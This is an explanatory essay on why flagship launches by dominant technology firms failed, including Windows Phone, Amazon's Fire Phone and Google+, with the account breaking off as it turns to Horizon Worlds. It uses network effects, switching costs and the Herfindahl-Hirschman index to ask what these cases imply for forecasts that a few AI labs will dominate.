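# Failed flagship launches by dominant technology firms, and what they imply for forecasts of AI concentration

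## The question and the terms it needs

A flagship launch is a product on which a firm publicly stakes its position in a new market. Several of the best-known flagship launches in computing failed even though the firms behind them already dominated another market and analysts had forecast success. Microsoft's phone operating system, Windows Phone, is one example. Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best available capability, and some forecasters expect a handful of them to turn their present lead into lasting dominance. The failed launches are relevant because that forecast depends in part on how well strength in one market, or in one generation of products, carries over to the next.

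### Platforms and what ties people to them

A dominant firm is one that leads an established market by a wide margin when it launches something new. For example, the only large supermarket in a town of corner shops is dominant in groceries. If it opens a bank under its own name and tells its shareholders that its future lies in banking, the bank is its flagship launch. The supermarket is still a newcomer to banking, and much of the trouble dominant firms run into comes from being new to the market they are entering.

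Many flagship products are platforms, meaning that other firms build on them or separate groups deal with each other through them. A games console is a platform because other companies write games for it, and a payment card is one because shoppers and shops do business through it. Gawer and Cusumano (2013), in *Industry Platforms and Ecosystem Innovation*, reserve the term "industry platform" for products that outside firms can build on. This excludes a dating bar, where two groups meet but nobody needs to build anything, though economists who study two-sided markets do count it as a platform. The wider definition is more convenient for studying failure, because a payment card that no shop accepts fails in much the same way as a console without games. Gawer and Cusumano also argue that a product can become a platform only if it performs a function essential to a larger technical system and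 solves a business problem for many firms and users, and that even these conditions are not sufficient.

A complement is a product that makes another more useful, as games do for a console. Gawer and Cusumano define A and B as complements if V(A+B) = (1 + h)(V(A) + V(B)), where V is the value a buyer places on a product and h is greater than zero. Suppose a buyer would pay 50 dollars for a console alone, because it also plays films, nothing for a game disc alone, and 200 dollars for the two together. Then h is 3, and most of the console's value to that buyer comes from a game that the console's maker may not produce. Other companies have a reason to hesitate before making complements, because the platform's owner can later enter their market and squeeze their margins, and has difficulty making a believable promise not to.

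A product has a direct network effect when it is worth more to each user the more other people use it. The telephone is the usual example, since every new subscriber is someone else to call. An indirect network effect works through complementary products. For example, more console owners attract more games, and more games attract more owners. But Gawer and Cusumano cite Kevin Boudreau's finding that, in mobile computing, having many makers of complementary products discourages others from joining beyond some point.

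Both kinds of network effect make expectations matter, because buyers want to join whatever network other buyers are going to join. A network that looks like winning may win for that reason alone, which economists call tipping. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, argues that this usually favours established firms: each buyer may choose a poor product from a firm with past successes, simply because each expects the others to choose it. Here is a respectable theoretical reason for analysts to forecast success when a dominant firm launches something. The same theory also supplies a reason for doubt. If another firm's network already occupies the new market, the dominant firm is the entrant, and Klemperer judges that entry against incompatible, privately owned networks is often nearly impossible. So the prediction turns on whether the market has already tipped when the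 dominant firm arrives, and on whether buyers' expectations follow the famous name or the crowd. (Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute that network effects are significant in general. Klemperer thinks theirs is probably a minority view.)

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to move a bank account or the frequent-flyer points a traveller gives up by changing airlines. Unlike a network effect, it can hold a customer even if nobody else uses the product. Switching costs help a leader keep its customers, but Klemperer describes how they can also reduce its share. If a firm has to charge old and new customers the same price, a firm with many captive customers gains more by charging them a high price than by courting new ones. An entrant can then undercut it for the newcomers, so large shares tend to shrink.

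Multi-homing means using, or building for, several competing platforms at once. A shopper who carries two payment cards is multi-homing, and so is a driver who takes fares from two ride-hailing apps. When multi-homing is easy, a new platform can win users without persuading them to leave the old one. Incompatible products make it harder. An iPhone app runs only on Apple's devices, for example, so a developer who wants to reach other phones has to redo some of the work.

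### What counts as a failure

A launch counts as a failure if its results fall far below what the firm itself or independent forecasters stated in advance. Bad reviews are not enough, because reviewers judge the product, while the forecast was about how many people would buy or use it. The test requires a forecast recorded before the outcome and a result in comparable units. Windows Phone clearly counts as a failure by this test. In March 2011 the research firm IDC predicted that Microsoft's phone systems would take 20.9 percent of the smartphone market by 2015, as AppleInsider's *IDC predicts Windows Phone will top Apple's iOS in market share* reported. Gartner (2016), another research firm, counted 1.1 percent in the last quarter of 2015.

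Forecasts often carry conditions. IDC's June 2011 forecast assumed that the phone maker Nokia's move to Windows Phone would go smoothly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011). When such a condition isn't met, the forecaster has an excuse, but the launch has still failed, because the company was responsible for meeting the condition.

The test is biased against products that raised high expectations. A profitable product fails if it falls short of a wildly optimistic forecast, while a dud that nobody expected anything from does not. This bias is appropriate for judging forecasts, which depends on the gap between expectation and result. But a collection of failures, however long, cannot show how often dominant firms fail, because it leaves out their successes.

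### Three claims about dominance

People who predict that a few labs will dominate AI may mean any of three things. The first is leader persistence, where the firm now ahead stays ahead. The second is market concentration, where a few firms hold the market, whether or not they are today's leaders. The third is that the leader will gain so much power that customers, rivals and perhaps governments have to accept its terms. A failed flagship launch is evidence about persistence, because a leader tried to carry its lead into a new market and could not. It is weak evidence about concentration, because another firm may take that whole market instead.

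Concentration has a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's share in percent. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader here makes 40 percent of the sales but accounts for more than half of the index. The maximum is 10,000, when one firm has the entire market, and the index is near zero when there are many tiny firms. Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), studying concentration along the AI supply chain, explains that dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same figure. An HHI of 3,000 is therefore equivalent to about 3.3 equal firms.

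US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. For example, a market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000, which is above the line, and a market of six has 1,667, which is below it, according to *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines. Markets between 1,000 and 1,800 are "moderately concentrated," according to the department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). The agencies use the index to judge mergers. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, so if the two smallest firms in the invented market merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. If a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800, the agencies presume it is illegal unless the firms rebut the presumption.

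The threshold is a convention. It was 1,800 from 1982, rose to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* criticized that decision, arguing that judging mergers by market share is out of date.

The formula does not record which firm holds which share. If the firm with 40 percent falls to 10 while the firm with 10 percent rises to 40, the HHI is still 3,000, though the old leader has lost three-quarters of its share. A firm can also keep its lead for a long time in a market that is not concentrated. It could hold 15 percent for thirty years against seventeen rivals with 5 percent each, and the HHI would be 650 throughout.

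The smartphone market is a real case in which the leader collapsed while concentration rose. In 2009 Symbian, which ran on Nokia's phones, was the leading smartphone operating system, with 46.9 percent of sales according to Gartner (2010). Google's Android had 3.9 percent, and the HHI was about 2,900. By the last quarter of 2015 Symbian was too small for Gartner to list separately, and all the unlisted systems together had 0.2 percent. Android had 80.7 percent, and the HHI was about 6,800. It would have been badly wrong to infer from the concentration of 2009 that Symbian would last, or from Symbian's fall that the market was opening up. The market also became far more concentrated than it would have been had Microsoft's Windows Phone succeeded as IDC predicted in June 2011, when it forecast a share of about 43 percent for Android in 2015.

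The answer also depends on what one counts as the market. If one sorts the same 403 million phones by maker, Samsung leads with 20.7 percent, and the five makers that Gartner lists contribute only about 850 points to the HHI. The other makers had at most 4.5 percent each, so together they add no more than about 200. An industry can therefore be highly concentrated at one level but not at another, as AI is. Akimitsu puts the HHI near 1,150 for usage of AI models, based on one platform that routes requests to many suppliers, and at 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips.

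Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, describes two rival views of how long market leaders last. The first, which he links to the business historian Alfred Chandler, is that they last a long time. One argument for it is that leadership reflects superior capabilities, which change slowly. The second, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that rivals soon leapfrog the leader. Sutton objects that neither side has a benchmark, so they can disagree about whether a twenty-year lead is long or short. As a benchmark he proposes a random walk, in which a narrowing of the gap between the leader and its nearest rival makes neither further narrowing nor recovery more likely.

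Leads last surprisingly long even when they follow a random walk, for reasons that Sutton calls "more a matter of arithmetic than economics". Suppose two players toss a fair coin many times, one scoring on heads and the other on tails. The chance that the lead never changes hands in the second half of the game is about one half, however long the game. A firm that has led for ten years may therefore have been no more capable than its closest rival. To infer that it will keep leading, a forecaster needs evidence of a mechanism that restores the lead when it shrinks.

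Showing that a firm has power over others takes more than evidence of concentration. Akimitsu, following the economist Carl Shapiro, holds that concentration by itself is not a reliable measure of market power, since shares can also become concentrated because efficient firms win customers. Klemperer adds that where buyers coordinate easily on the best offer, competition to win an entire market can be unusually fierce, even though one firm ends up with all of it. Market power may also be temporary. Evans and Schmalensee, in *Some Economic Aspects of Antitrust Analysis in Dynamically Competitive Industries*, argue that most leaders in such industries have considerable market power in the short run but are still vulnerable to drastic innovation.

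A seller has power when buyers would find it hard to do without what it sells. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, distinguishes two sources of this power. Switching costs give a seller power over its existing buyers, and network effects give it power over other buyers as well. A third source is control of an input that nobody else can supply, and Akimitsu shows why the input's price may be the wrong thing to watch. A small price rise increases the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so if the input makes up 1 percent of the cost, a 10 percent price rise adds about a tenth of a percent. But if the supplier stops selling, the product can't be made at all. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts. China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply, put gallium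 exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024.

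## Developers who did not come: Windows Phone

Microsoft released Windows Phone in October 2010 to replace Windows Mobile, its older phone system, which had been losing share for years. Windows already ran most of the world's personal computers, and Microsoft could wait for a new product to catch on. But no large phone maker committed itself to the system until February 2011, when Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones, announced that it would abandon its own system, Symbian, and build its smartphones on Windows Phone. Analysts raised their forecasts for Windows Phone within weeks.

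### The forecasts and the results

In March, IDC (2011) forecast that Microsoft's phone systems would grow from 5.5 percent of the smartphone market in 2011 to 20.9 percent in 2015, ahead of the iPhone at 15.3 percent. In April, Gartner (2011) published a forecast that it had raised "solely by virtue of Microsoft's alliance with Nokia". It gave Microsoft 5.6 percent in 2011, 10.8 percent in 2012 and 19.5 percent in 2015, according to the table reprinted a year later by Global Nerdy (2012), the blog of a former Microsoft employee whose job had been to persuade programmers to write for its systems. Pyramid Research, a less well-known firm, expected Windows Phone to overtake Android with almost 40 percent.

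| Year | IDC forecast, March 2011 (%) | Gartner forecast, April 2011 (%) | IDC count (%) | Gartner count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 1.8 | |
| 2012 | | 10.8 | 2.5 | |
| 2013 | | | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 2014 | | | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 2015 | 20.9 | 19.5 | about 2.0 | 1.9 |

The counts for 2011 and 2012 come from IDC (2013), and those for 2013 and 2014 from IDC's *Android and iOS Squeeze the Competition* (2015) and Gartner (2015). For 2015, Gartner's four quarterly counts add up to 26.7 million Windows phones. IDC's *4G smartphones to surpass 1 billion mark in shipments for 2016* (2016) put 2016 shipments at 6.1 million, a fall of 79.1 percent, which implies about 29 million in 2015. BetaNews' *IDC says I won't have to kiss Steve Ballmer's feet* (2012) gives a lower figure for 2011, 1.2 percent, perhaps because it leaves out the old Windows Mobile phones.

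The forecasts of Windows Phone's market share in 2015 were about ten times too high, whichever count one uses. The error in units was somewhat smaller. IDC expected the whole market to reach 982 million phones that year, so a 20 percent share meant nearly 200 million Windows phones. The market reached 1.4 billion, and fewer than 30 million of those were Windows phones.

IDC's later forecasts also predicted, each time, that Windows Phone would grow quickly from a small base within a few years. In June 2011 IDC cut its forecast of that year's market share to 3.8 percent but left 2015 above 20 percent, the Los Angeles Times reported. Neowin (2016) reports that IDC expected 19.2 percent by 2016 in its June 2012 forecast, 7.0 percent by 2018 in its February 2014 forecast, and 5.6 percent by the end of 2014. IDC gave up on growth only in late 2015, when it forecast a share below 3 percent for 2019,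 according to Business Insider's *The research firm that once thought Microsoft would beat the iPhone* (2015).

### Where Symbian's buyers went

IDC forecast in March 2011 that Microsoft's market share would rise from 5.5 percent in 2011 to 20.9 percent in 2015, while Symbian's would fall by 20.7 points from 20.9 percent. The match between Symbian's starting share and Microsoft's final share is partly a coincidence, since Microsoft needed to gain only 15.4 points, but the two changes are related. IDC was assuming, as Business Insider explains, that people and businesses who bought Symbian phones would move to whatever system Nokia chose next. Weintraub (2011), in *IDC*, objected on the day of the forecast that it was not as easy as "sliding Symbian's 20.9% market share over to Windows".

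The figures for 2012, the first full year of Nokia's Windows phones, support his view. Symbian shipments fell by 57.6 million, from 81.5 million to 23.9 million, while Windows phone shipments rose by 8.9 million. Even if former Symbian customers bought all the additional Windows phones, those phones replaced only about 15 percent of the loss. Most of Nokia's customers went to Android, which grew by more than 250 million phones that year, or to iOS, which grew by more than 40 million.

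Much of what kept Nokia's Symbian customers with the company was that they knew the system and had apps for it. Moving to Windows Phone meant learning a new system and replacing every app, because Symbian apps did not run on it. These customers could switch to an Android phone just as easily, so there was less reason to assume they would stay with Nokia. Switching costs protect a seller only as long as customers can avoid them by staying.

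The timing made things worse, because Nokia announced the change in early 2011 but could not deliver Windows phones in large numbers until 2012. For about a year, it was selling a system it had publicly abandoned. Symbian ended 2011 with 16.5 percent of the market, well below IDC's forecast, which had been conditional on a smooth transition. Its share was 3.3 percent in 2012, below the 5.2 percent Gartner had expected. Many of the customers Nokia was supposed to move to Windows Phone had left by the time it had new phones to offer.

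### Why a small platform stays small

Those customers had to choose a new system, and apps were a large part of the choice. Developers, in turn, prefer a phone with many buyers, because an app costs about as much to write for a thousand customers as for a million. This mutual dependence is called an indirect network effect. It also works in reverse, since losing either buyers or developers makes the phone less attractive to the other group.

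An invented example shows where growth turns into decline. A developer with a successful iPhone app can port it to another system, meaning rewrite it to run there, for 100,000 dollars. One percent of that platform's users would install the app, and it would earn 50 cents from each of them. If the platform has N users, the developer's profit is

profit = N × 0.01 × $0.50 − $100,000

which comes to zero when N is 20 million. On a platform with 15 million users the app brings in 75,000 dollars and loses 25,000, so the developer stays away.

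Suppose every developer faces the same figures, and the phone would attract 60 million users with their apps and 5 million without them. If it starts with 25 million users, the apps arrive and the platform grows to 60 million. If the same phone starts with 15 million, no apps arrive, and the number falls towards 5 million as owners replace their phones. But if all the developers believe at 15 million that the platform is heading for 60 million, they will port their apps and turn out to be right, since each app will then bring in 300,000 dollars. A confident forecast from a well-known research firm may help create such a belief, but Windows Phone had several in 2011 and they were not enough.

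The 20 million threshold varies with an app's appeal. An app that a fifth of users would install breaks even with one million users, while an app for one user in a thousand needs 200 million. A platform of 15 million could therefore attract any app that at least 1.3 percent of its users would install, but it will lack most of the small ones, such as a local bank's app. Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin (2020), in *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition*, built this variety into the standard model of tipping to explain why Android and Apple have shared the American market about equally for years, although that market tipped against Windows Mobile and most other countries tipped to Android. Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin (2014), in *Platform Choice by Mobile App Developers*, found that developers of the most popular apps have strong reasons to multi-home on iOS and Android, which makes it unlikely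 that either will drive out the other. A third platform benefits from multi-homing only if it is big enough to cover the cost of the extra port.

A developer with a small staff also has to compare the port with other uses of the same money, so breaking even is not enough. Suppose that spending 100,000 dollars on the app's Android version would raise its reach there from 1.0 to 1.2 percent of 500 million users. That would bring in 500,000 dollars, and the port would bring in as much only if the smaller platform had 100 million users. If Android doubled in size, the smaller platform would need 200 million. A small platform can therefore gain users every year and still become a worse use of a developer's time. Something like this happened in 2014, when shipments of Windows phones grew by 4.2 percent and shipments of Android phones by 32 percent.

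In the Technology Policy Institute's *Life on the Dark Side of Network Effects*, a user who had given up on a Windows phone points out that Google has the same incentive as a child programming in a garage.

### Paying for apps

In April 2012, as Nokia was about to release the Lumia 900, its new Windows phone for the American market, Microsoft's store had just over 70,000 apps. Apple had more than 600,000 and Android nearly 400,000, according to Fortune's *How many iPhone app developers can Microsoft buy?* (2012). Netflix, YouTube and Amazon's Kindle app were available on Windows Phone, but Instagram, Pandora and all of Zynga's games were missing. Popular apps like these should come first, so the example with a single break-even line cannot explain their absence, which was probably due to the developers' other options. Instagram, for example, had about a dozen employees and had released its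 Android version only that week.

Microsoft offered developers free phones and prominent places in its store, and when that did not persuade enough of them, it offered money. Fortune, drawing on reporting in the New York Times, put the cost of developing an app at $60,000 to $600,000 and named Foursquare and the humour site Cheezburger among the firms that had accepted payment. Microsoft also paid Facebook to write an app for its phones, according to *Quantifying Network Effects in Mobile App Markets*, a research proposal from the Wharton School. Microsoft and Nokia together put $23 million into AppCampus, a programme for developers. But GeekWire noted that offers of money did not always work.

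At the costs that Fortune reported, 23 million dollars would pay for only 38 to 383 apps, while Android was ahead by about 330,000. No phone needs most of those, and a few hundred well-chosen apps might have satisfied most buyers. But a subsidy has to cover the profit a developer gives up on Android as well as any loss. In the invented example, a developer on a platform of 15 million users needs 25,000 dollars to break even, but 425,000 to match what the same work would earn on Android. Apps also need updates, so the platform's owner has to keep paying until the platform has grown.

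Delays in getting apps can hurt a platform even if the apps eventually arrive. Singh, Hosanagar and Nevo (2021), in *Network Externalities and Cross-Platform App Development in Mobile Platforms*, modelled handset demand to measure what a platform loses when some apps reach it late. They also studied tools that let developers write an app once and release it on several platforms. In the example, a tool that halves the cost of porting lowers the break-even point from 20 million users to 10 million.

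Porting costs do not seem to have been the main obstacle for Windows Phone, though. In May 2012 the blog Global Nerdy called it probably the easiest phone system to write apps for, but still advised developers to leave it unless a customer was paying them well, adding that for quite a few of them the customer was Microsoft. The reason it gave was market share, which it thought had to reach at least 10 percent for a phone system to survive.

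Joe Belfiore, the Microsoft executive in charge of Windows 10, gave the same explanation when he announced in October 2017 that the company was no longer developing new features for phones. He said Microsoft had paid developers and written apps for them, but the "volume of users is too low for most companies to invest". Meyer (2017), in *Microsoft Has Given Up On Trying to Make Windows Phones a Thing*, reported that Belfiore had himself switched to another system, partly for its wider choice of apps. Executives have an interest in blaming circumstances, but Belfiore's own switch is an example of the other half of the loop, in which users leave for systems with more apps.

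### The handset makers and the purchase of Nokia

Microsoft needed phone makers as well as app developers. It licensed Windows Phone to other companies, which had to design and sell the phones. Like app developers, they could justify the cost only if they expected enough customers, and Google charged no licence fee for Android. Sony and LG had pulled back from Windows Phone by the spring of 2012, according to the Nokia analyst Tomi Ahonen. Nokia made 76 percent of all Windows phones that year, according to IDC, and the few other makers were experimenting with the system while also supporting Android. By the end of 2013 Nokia's share was nearly 90 percent, according to ABI Research's *Q4 2013 Smartphone OS Results*. HTC and Samsung still sold some expensive Windows models in 2014. IDC later attributed Windows Phone's weak results largely to the lack of support from handset makers.

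So Microsoft depended on a single company, and that company was in trouble. Business Insider's *By the time Microsoft bought Nokia, it was way too late* reported that Nokia was planning to move to Android, which it had rejected in 2011. In September 2013 Microsoft agreed to pay 3.79 billion euros for Nokia's phone business and 1.65 billion for a licence to its patents, about 7.2 billion dollars in all (Microsoft, 2013). Microsoft told investors that its gross margin on each Windows phone Nokia sold was under 10 dollars and would rise above 40 (GeekWire). It aimed for 15 percent of the smartphone market by 2018, about four times its share at the time (Engadget).

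Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, asked his senior managers to vote on the Nokia purchase. Satya Nadella, who succeeded him before the deal closed, voted no. In his 2017 memoir, as quoted by NDTV, Nadella writes that he did not see why the world needed a third phone ecosystem "unless we changed the rules". But Frank Gillett, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Fortune (2015) that no one else was betting on Windows Phone and that Microsoft had to be in the business. Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Admits He Was Against Nokia Acquisition* argues that Nokia's departure would have doomed the platform, and that the purchase did not save it either.

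The purchase secured a supply of phones but gave app developers no new reason to come. It also made Microsoft a direct competitor of the handset makers it wanted as licensees. Gawer and Cusumano describe the fear of such competition among firms that build on someone else's platform. Most of the handset makers had left before the purchase, so this fear can't explain their departure, though it may have discouraged them from returning.

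The deal closed in April 2014. In July 2015 Microsoft wrote off 7.6 billion dollars on it, more than it had agreed to pay, and announced up to 7,800 job cuts, mostly in the phone business (Microsoft, 2015). Windows Phone's share in 2016 was 0.4 percent, so the launch missed both Microsoft's own target and the analysts' forecasts.

### Other explanations

People who used Windows Phone often liked it, which makes a poor product a less likely explanation for its failure. Boing Boing's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) describes the system as fast, intuitive and beautifully designed, and argues that Microsoft gave up too early. When asked in 2023 about decisions he regretted, Nadella named the exit from phones. Nokia's Windows phones had also passed 10 percent of the market in nine countries by 2013, according to Trefis' *Microsoft Acquires Nokia's Phone Division To Bolster Its Windows Phone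 Business* (2013).

Pyramid Research attributed the slow start to high prices, and it forecast a share of nearly 40 percent because it expected Nokia to make Windows phones cheap. By 2014 Microsoft and Nokia were selling many entry-level models, but the share fell from 3.3 to 2.7 percent.

Late arrival is a more serious explanation for Windows Phone's failure. In 2011, Windows Phone's first full year, Android and iOS already had 68.1 percent of shipments, and in 2012 they had 87.6 percent. But Android was a small newcomer far behind Symbian in 2009, and it overtook Symbian within two years. Microsoft also had experience with phones, since Windows Mobile was older than the iPhone. Arriving late hurt Windows Phone because Android and iOS already had the apps and the developers' attention, so lateness is less an alternative to the network effect than a reason it worked against Microsoft.

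Windows Phone had its best year after a break in its upgrade path, which some owners blamed for its troubles. Windows Phone 7 devices could not run Windows Phone 8, which came out at the end of 2012. Five months earlier, a reader of Global Nerdy was already complaining that Nokia's new models would soon be obsolete. The break gave buyers a good reason to wait and may have slowed Windows Phone down. Still, shipments in the quarter of the release were 150 percent higher than a year before, and annual shipments rose from 17.9 million in 2012 to 33.5 million in 2013.

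The evidence on mobile carriers is mixed. According to Global Nerdy, they favoured Android in their shops, but Ryan Reith of IDC said in 2013 that carriers had been asking for more variety among phone systems. Carriers have an interest in a third supplier because it would weaken the other two in negotiations. If they did steer customers to Android, they acted against that interest, perhaps because Android phones were easier to sell.

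Microsoft's retreat explains the final collapse better than any of these explanations. In the first half of 2015, customers bought 16.5 million Windows phones, slightly more than the 15.7 million of a year earlier, according to Gartner's quarterly counts (2015). In the second half, after the write-off and the job cuts, they bought 10.3 million, down from 19.5 million a year earlier. But the retreat cannot explain why Windows Phone's market share never passed 3.3 percent in the years when Microsoft was paying developers and buying Nokia.

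Amazon's Fire Phone, which went on sale in July 2014, failed faster. Amazon dominated online retailing in the United States, and its phone ran a modified version of Android, so developers could easily bring over many Android apps. But Google licenses its own apps, including Maps and the Play store, only for versions of Android that it approves, and the Fire Phone had none of them. Amazon's own store offered about 240,000 apps, while Google's had more than a million. Amazon sold the phone through a single American carrier, AT&T, at the price of a new iPhone, and cut that price from 199 dollars to 99 cents within seven weeks. In October it took a charge of 170 million dollars, mainly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers. The high price and the single carrier make it hard to say how much the missing apps contributed to the failure.

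## Users who did not move: Google+ and Horizon Worlds

A social network needs outside developers less than a phone does, because its users make most of what other users come to see. When Google launched its social network, Google+, in June 2011, it already had plenty of people to offer it to. Google (2011) said in its launch announcement that over a billion people trusted the company. Facebook, the leading social network, had about 700 million users (Boulton, 2011, *Google+ Facebook Rival Pushes Private Sharing*).

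### Accounts and minutes

Google committed heavily to Google+. Vic Gundotra, the executive behind it, pitched it to colleagues as "Create a social network or risk everything", according to PhocusWire's *A post mortem on the demise of Google Plus*. He won over Larry Page, who had just returned as chief executive. More than 1,000 people worked on the project, compared with barely a dozen on Buzz, Google's previous social product, according to Slashdot's *Inside the Failure of Google+*.

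Google+ let users sort their contacts into "Circles" and choose which circle saw each post. Google argued that Facebook-style sharing was clumsy because people show different things to their parents and their boss. Google+ also offered group video calls, called Hangouts, and automatic photo uploads from phones. To attract games, Google took 5 percent of developers' sales where Facebook took 30, according to Fortune (2011).

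Google then used its other services to bring people in. Fortune (2015) reported that anyone who registered for a Google account automatically got a Google+ profile. Google also restricted features on some of its popular sites for people without a Google+ account, according to gHacks' *Google to shut down Google+*.

Google+ gained 25 million users in its first month and had 90 million by early 2012. In December 2012, Gundotra announced in *Google+* (2012) that 500 million people had "upgraded", that 235 million were active across Google, and that 135 million were active in the stream, the feed of posts on Google+ itself. "Active" meant at least once a month, according to MarTech's *Google+ Hits 135 Million "In Stream" Users* (2012), and the 235 million included anyone who recommended an app in Google's store.

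Google+ was much further behind Facebook in time spent than in users. The research firm comScore found that the average user spent 3.3 minutes on Google+ in January 2012, down from 5.1 minutes in November, according to The World (2012). Facebook's 845 million users averaged about 7.5 hours. Google+ had about 11 percent as many users as Facebook, but even if all 90 million had spent the average time there, their total would have been less than 0.1 percent of Facebook's minutes.

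Google replied that its internal data showed higher use, according to TechSpot, and *Google+ a Ghost Town of User Engagement?* (Boulton, 2012) reports that comScore's figures left out phones and tablets. But even if use had been ten times what comScore measured, the average user would have spent only 33 minutes a month on Google+, compared with 450 on Facebook.

Time spent is a better measure of a free service than the number of users. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia chose total time spent as the best single measure of a social app's market share, because people often use several such apps and user counts include them once for each app.

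Google confirmed that engagement was low when it announced in October 2018 that it would close Google+ to consumers. Its post, *Project Strobe*, reported that 90 percent of user sessions lasted less than five seconds and that the network had not achieved "broad consumer or developer adoption". Many of those sessions were probably accidental clicks from other Google services, though Google did not say so. The company also had a reason to play down what users were losing, since the same post disclosed a bug that had exposed private profile details from up to 500,000 accounts to outside apps. But the low engagement had been reported years earlier. *Inside the failure of Google+* (Snell, 2015) quotes Mashable's reporting, in which a former employee recalled that six months after the launch people "weren't posting, weren't returning".

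### How a second network stays empty

An invented example shows how a company can have hundreds of millions of accounts and almost no activity. Suppose someone who already uses one network is considering a second. Joining costs 20 units of effort, because the user has to rebuild a list of contacts and keep up with another feed. The second network has better features, worth 5 units, and is worth 1 unit more for each contact who is active there. With n active contacts, the user's gain from joining is

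gain = 5 + n − 20

which is zero when n is 15. A user with 14 contacts there would lose 1 unit by joining, and a user with 16 would gain 1. If everyone's figures are the same, nobody joins until 15 contacts have, so nobody joins at all. Yet if everyone moved together, a user with 50 contacts would gain 35 units.

This threshold differs from the one that app developers face, which is a certain number of customers, whoever they are. A social network's user needs their own contacts to be on it, even if it already has a hundred million other users.

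Google's reach could change only part of this calculation. If an automatic profile saves the user 3 of the 20 units, the threshold falls from 15 contacts to 12. But a user with no active contacts on the network still sees an empty feed and has no reason to use it. Google can create accounts automatically, but each contact has to decide separately to become active.

Some people will join anyway, because they value the new features much more than others do. Someone who rates video calls at 25 units gains 5 by joining alone. If 3 people in 100 feel that way, a user with 100 friends will find 3 of them on the network, 12 short of the original threshold. So a network can have keen early users and still not spread to their friends.

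Even by Google's stricter count of active users, Google+ had only 135 million people in its stream when Facebook had 1.01 billion users, as Talking Points Memo noted. If those 135 million had been spread evenly among Facebook's users, someone with 100 friends would have found about 13 of them on Google+, and some of those would have visited only once that month.

Facebook's own researchers found much the same thing at the time. The American states that sued Facebook in December 2020 quoted their study in the State of New Jersey's *Facebook Complaint*. The study found that Google+ users were "enthusiastic" but had trouble persuading their friends to join, because Google+ did not yet differ enough from Facebook and because, with so many friends already on Facebook, switching costs were high. The states were Facebook's opponents and chose what to quote, but the researchers were writing for managers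 who wanted to know how serious the threat was.

Both reasons fit the example. When two networks are very similar, a friend who posts the same photo on both adds nothing on the second. Each contact there then adds zero instead of 1, so no number of contacts is enough to draw a user there.

Leaving Facebook also became harder the longer people used it, because they accumulated photos, comments and connections that they could not easily take with them. In its complaint against Facebook, the FTC (2021) called this a "ratchet effect". In January 2012 a Facebook executive wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, that holding all of users' photos was one of the most important ways to make switching costs very high.

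Facebook also improved its product. The states' complaint describes a plan to release one new product a week in response to Google+, and Facebook dropped a plan to stop users from removing their names from other people's photos. So Facebook's users benefited from Google+ even if they never opened it. In the example, if the established network copies the newcomer's better features, the 5-unit advantage disappears and the threshold rises from 15 contacts to 20. A newcomer therefore has to attract users faster than its rival can copy it.

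### What Google+ could have done differently

Former insiders also blamed the failure of Google+ on Google's slow move to phones. According to Business Insider, the company focused on high-resolution photos, which looked good on a desktop computer but loaded slowly on mobile devices. Google+ may have lost users as a result, but Facebook was also slow to adapt to phones and was able to recover because its users' friends were still there.

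A newcomer can avoid the threshold by offering something that does not depend on friends. In the example, an app that is better by 25 units attracts users who have no contacts on it. According to the FTC, Zuckerberg wrote in February 2012 that once someone wins at a "specific mechanic", others find it hard to displace them "without doing something different". TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, did this with a main feed of short videos, mostly from strangers, that an algorithm picks to match the viewer's interests. By the start of 2025, more than 170 million Americans used it each month.

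TikTok's success limits what one can conclude from the failure of Google+. Facebook's network of friends protected it from a similar network, but not from every rival for its users' time. The court found that by 2025 Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends. A new product can also import users' existing contacts, as Meta's Threads did by letting people follow the accounts they already followed on Instagram.

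Google's defenders argue that time spent in the Google+ stream was the wrong test. Wharton faculty members told Knowledge at Wharton that Google+ was the "glue" between Google's separate services and helped the company identify its customers. Google+ also laid the foundation for Google's single login across products and for the Google Photos app, according to Business Insider's *Why Google+ failed, according to Google insiders*.

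These are real gains, but the common login did not need a social network. It kept working after Google stopped requiring a Google+ profile for its other services in 2015. Google also kept a version of Google+ for companies when it closed the consumer one. Colleagues already have a reason to talk to each other, and an employer can move them all at once, which solves the problem in the example.

### Horizon Worlds and the metaverse forecasts

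In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual spaces where people would meet, work, play and shop. Its flagship was Horizon Worlds, an app in which people wearing virtual reality (VR) headsets appear as cartoon figures and visit three-dimensional places that other users have built. Zuckerberg hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade.

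In March 2022 the bank Citi estimated that the metaverse could be a market of 8 to 13 trillion dollars by 2030, with as many as 5 billion users. In June the consultancy McKinsey estimated that its value could reach 5 trillion dollars by then. Gartner predicted that a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in it by 2026.

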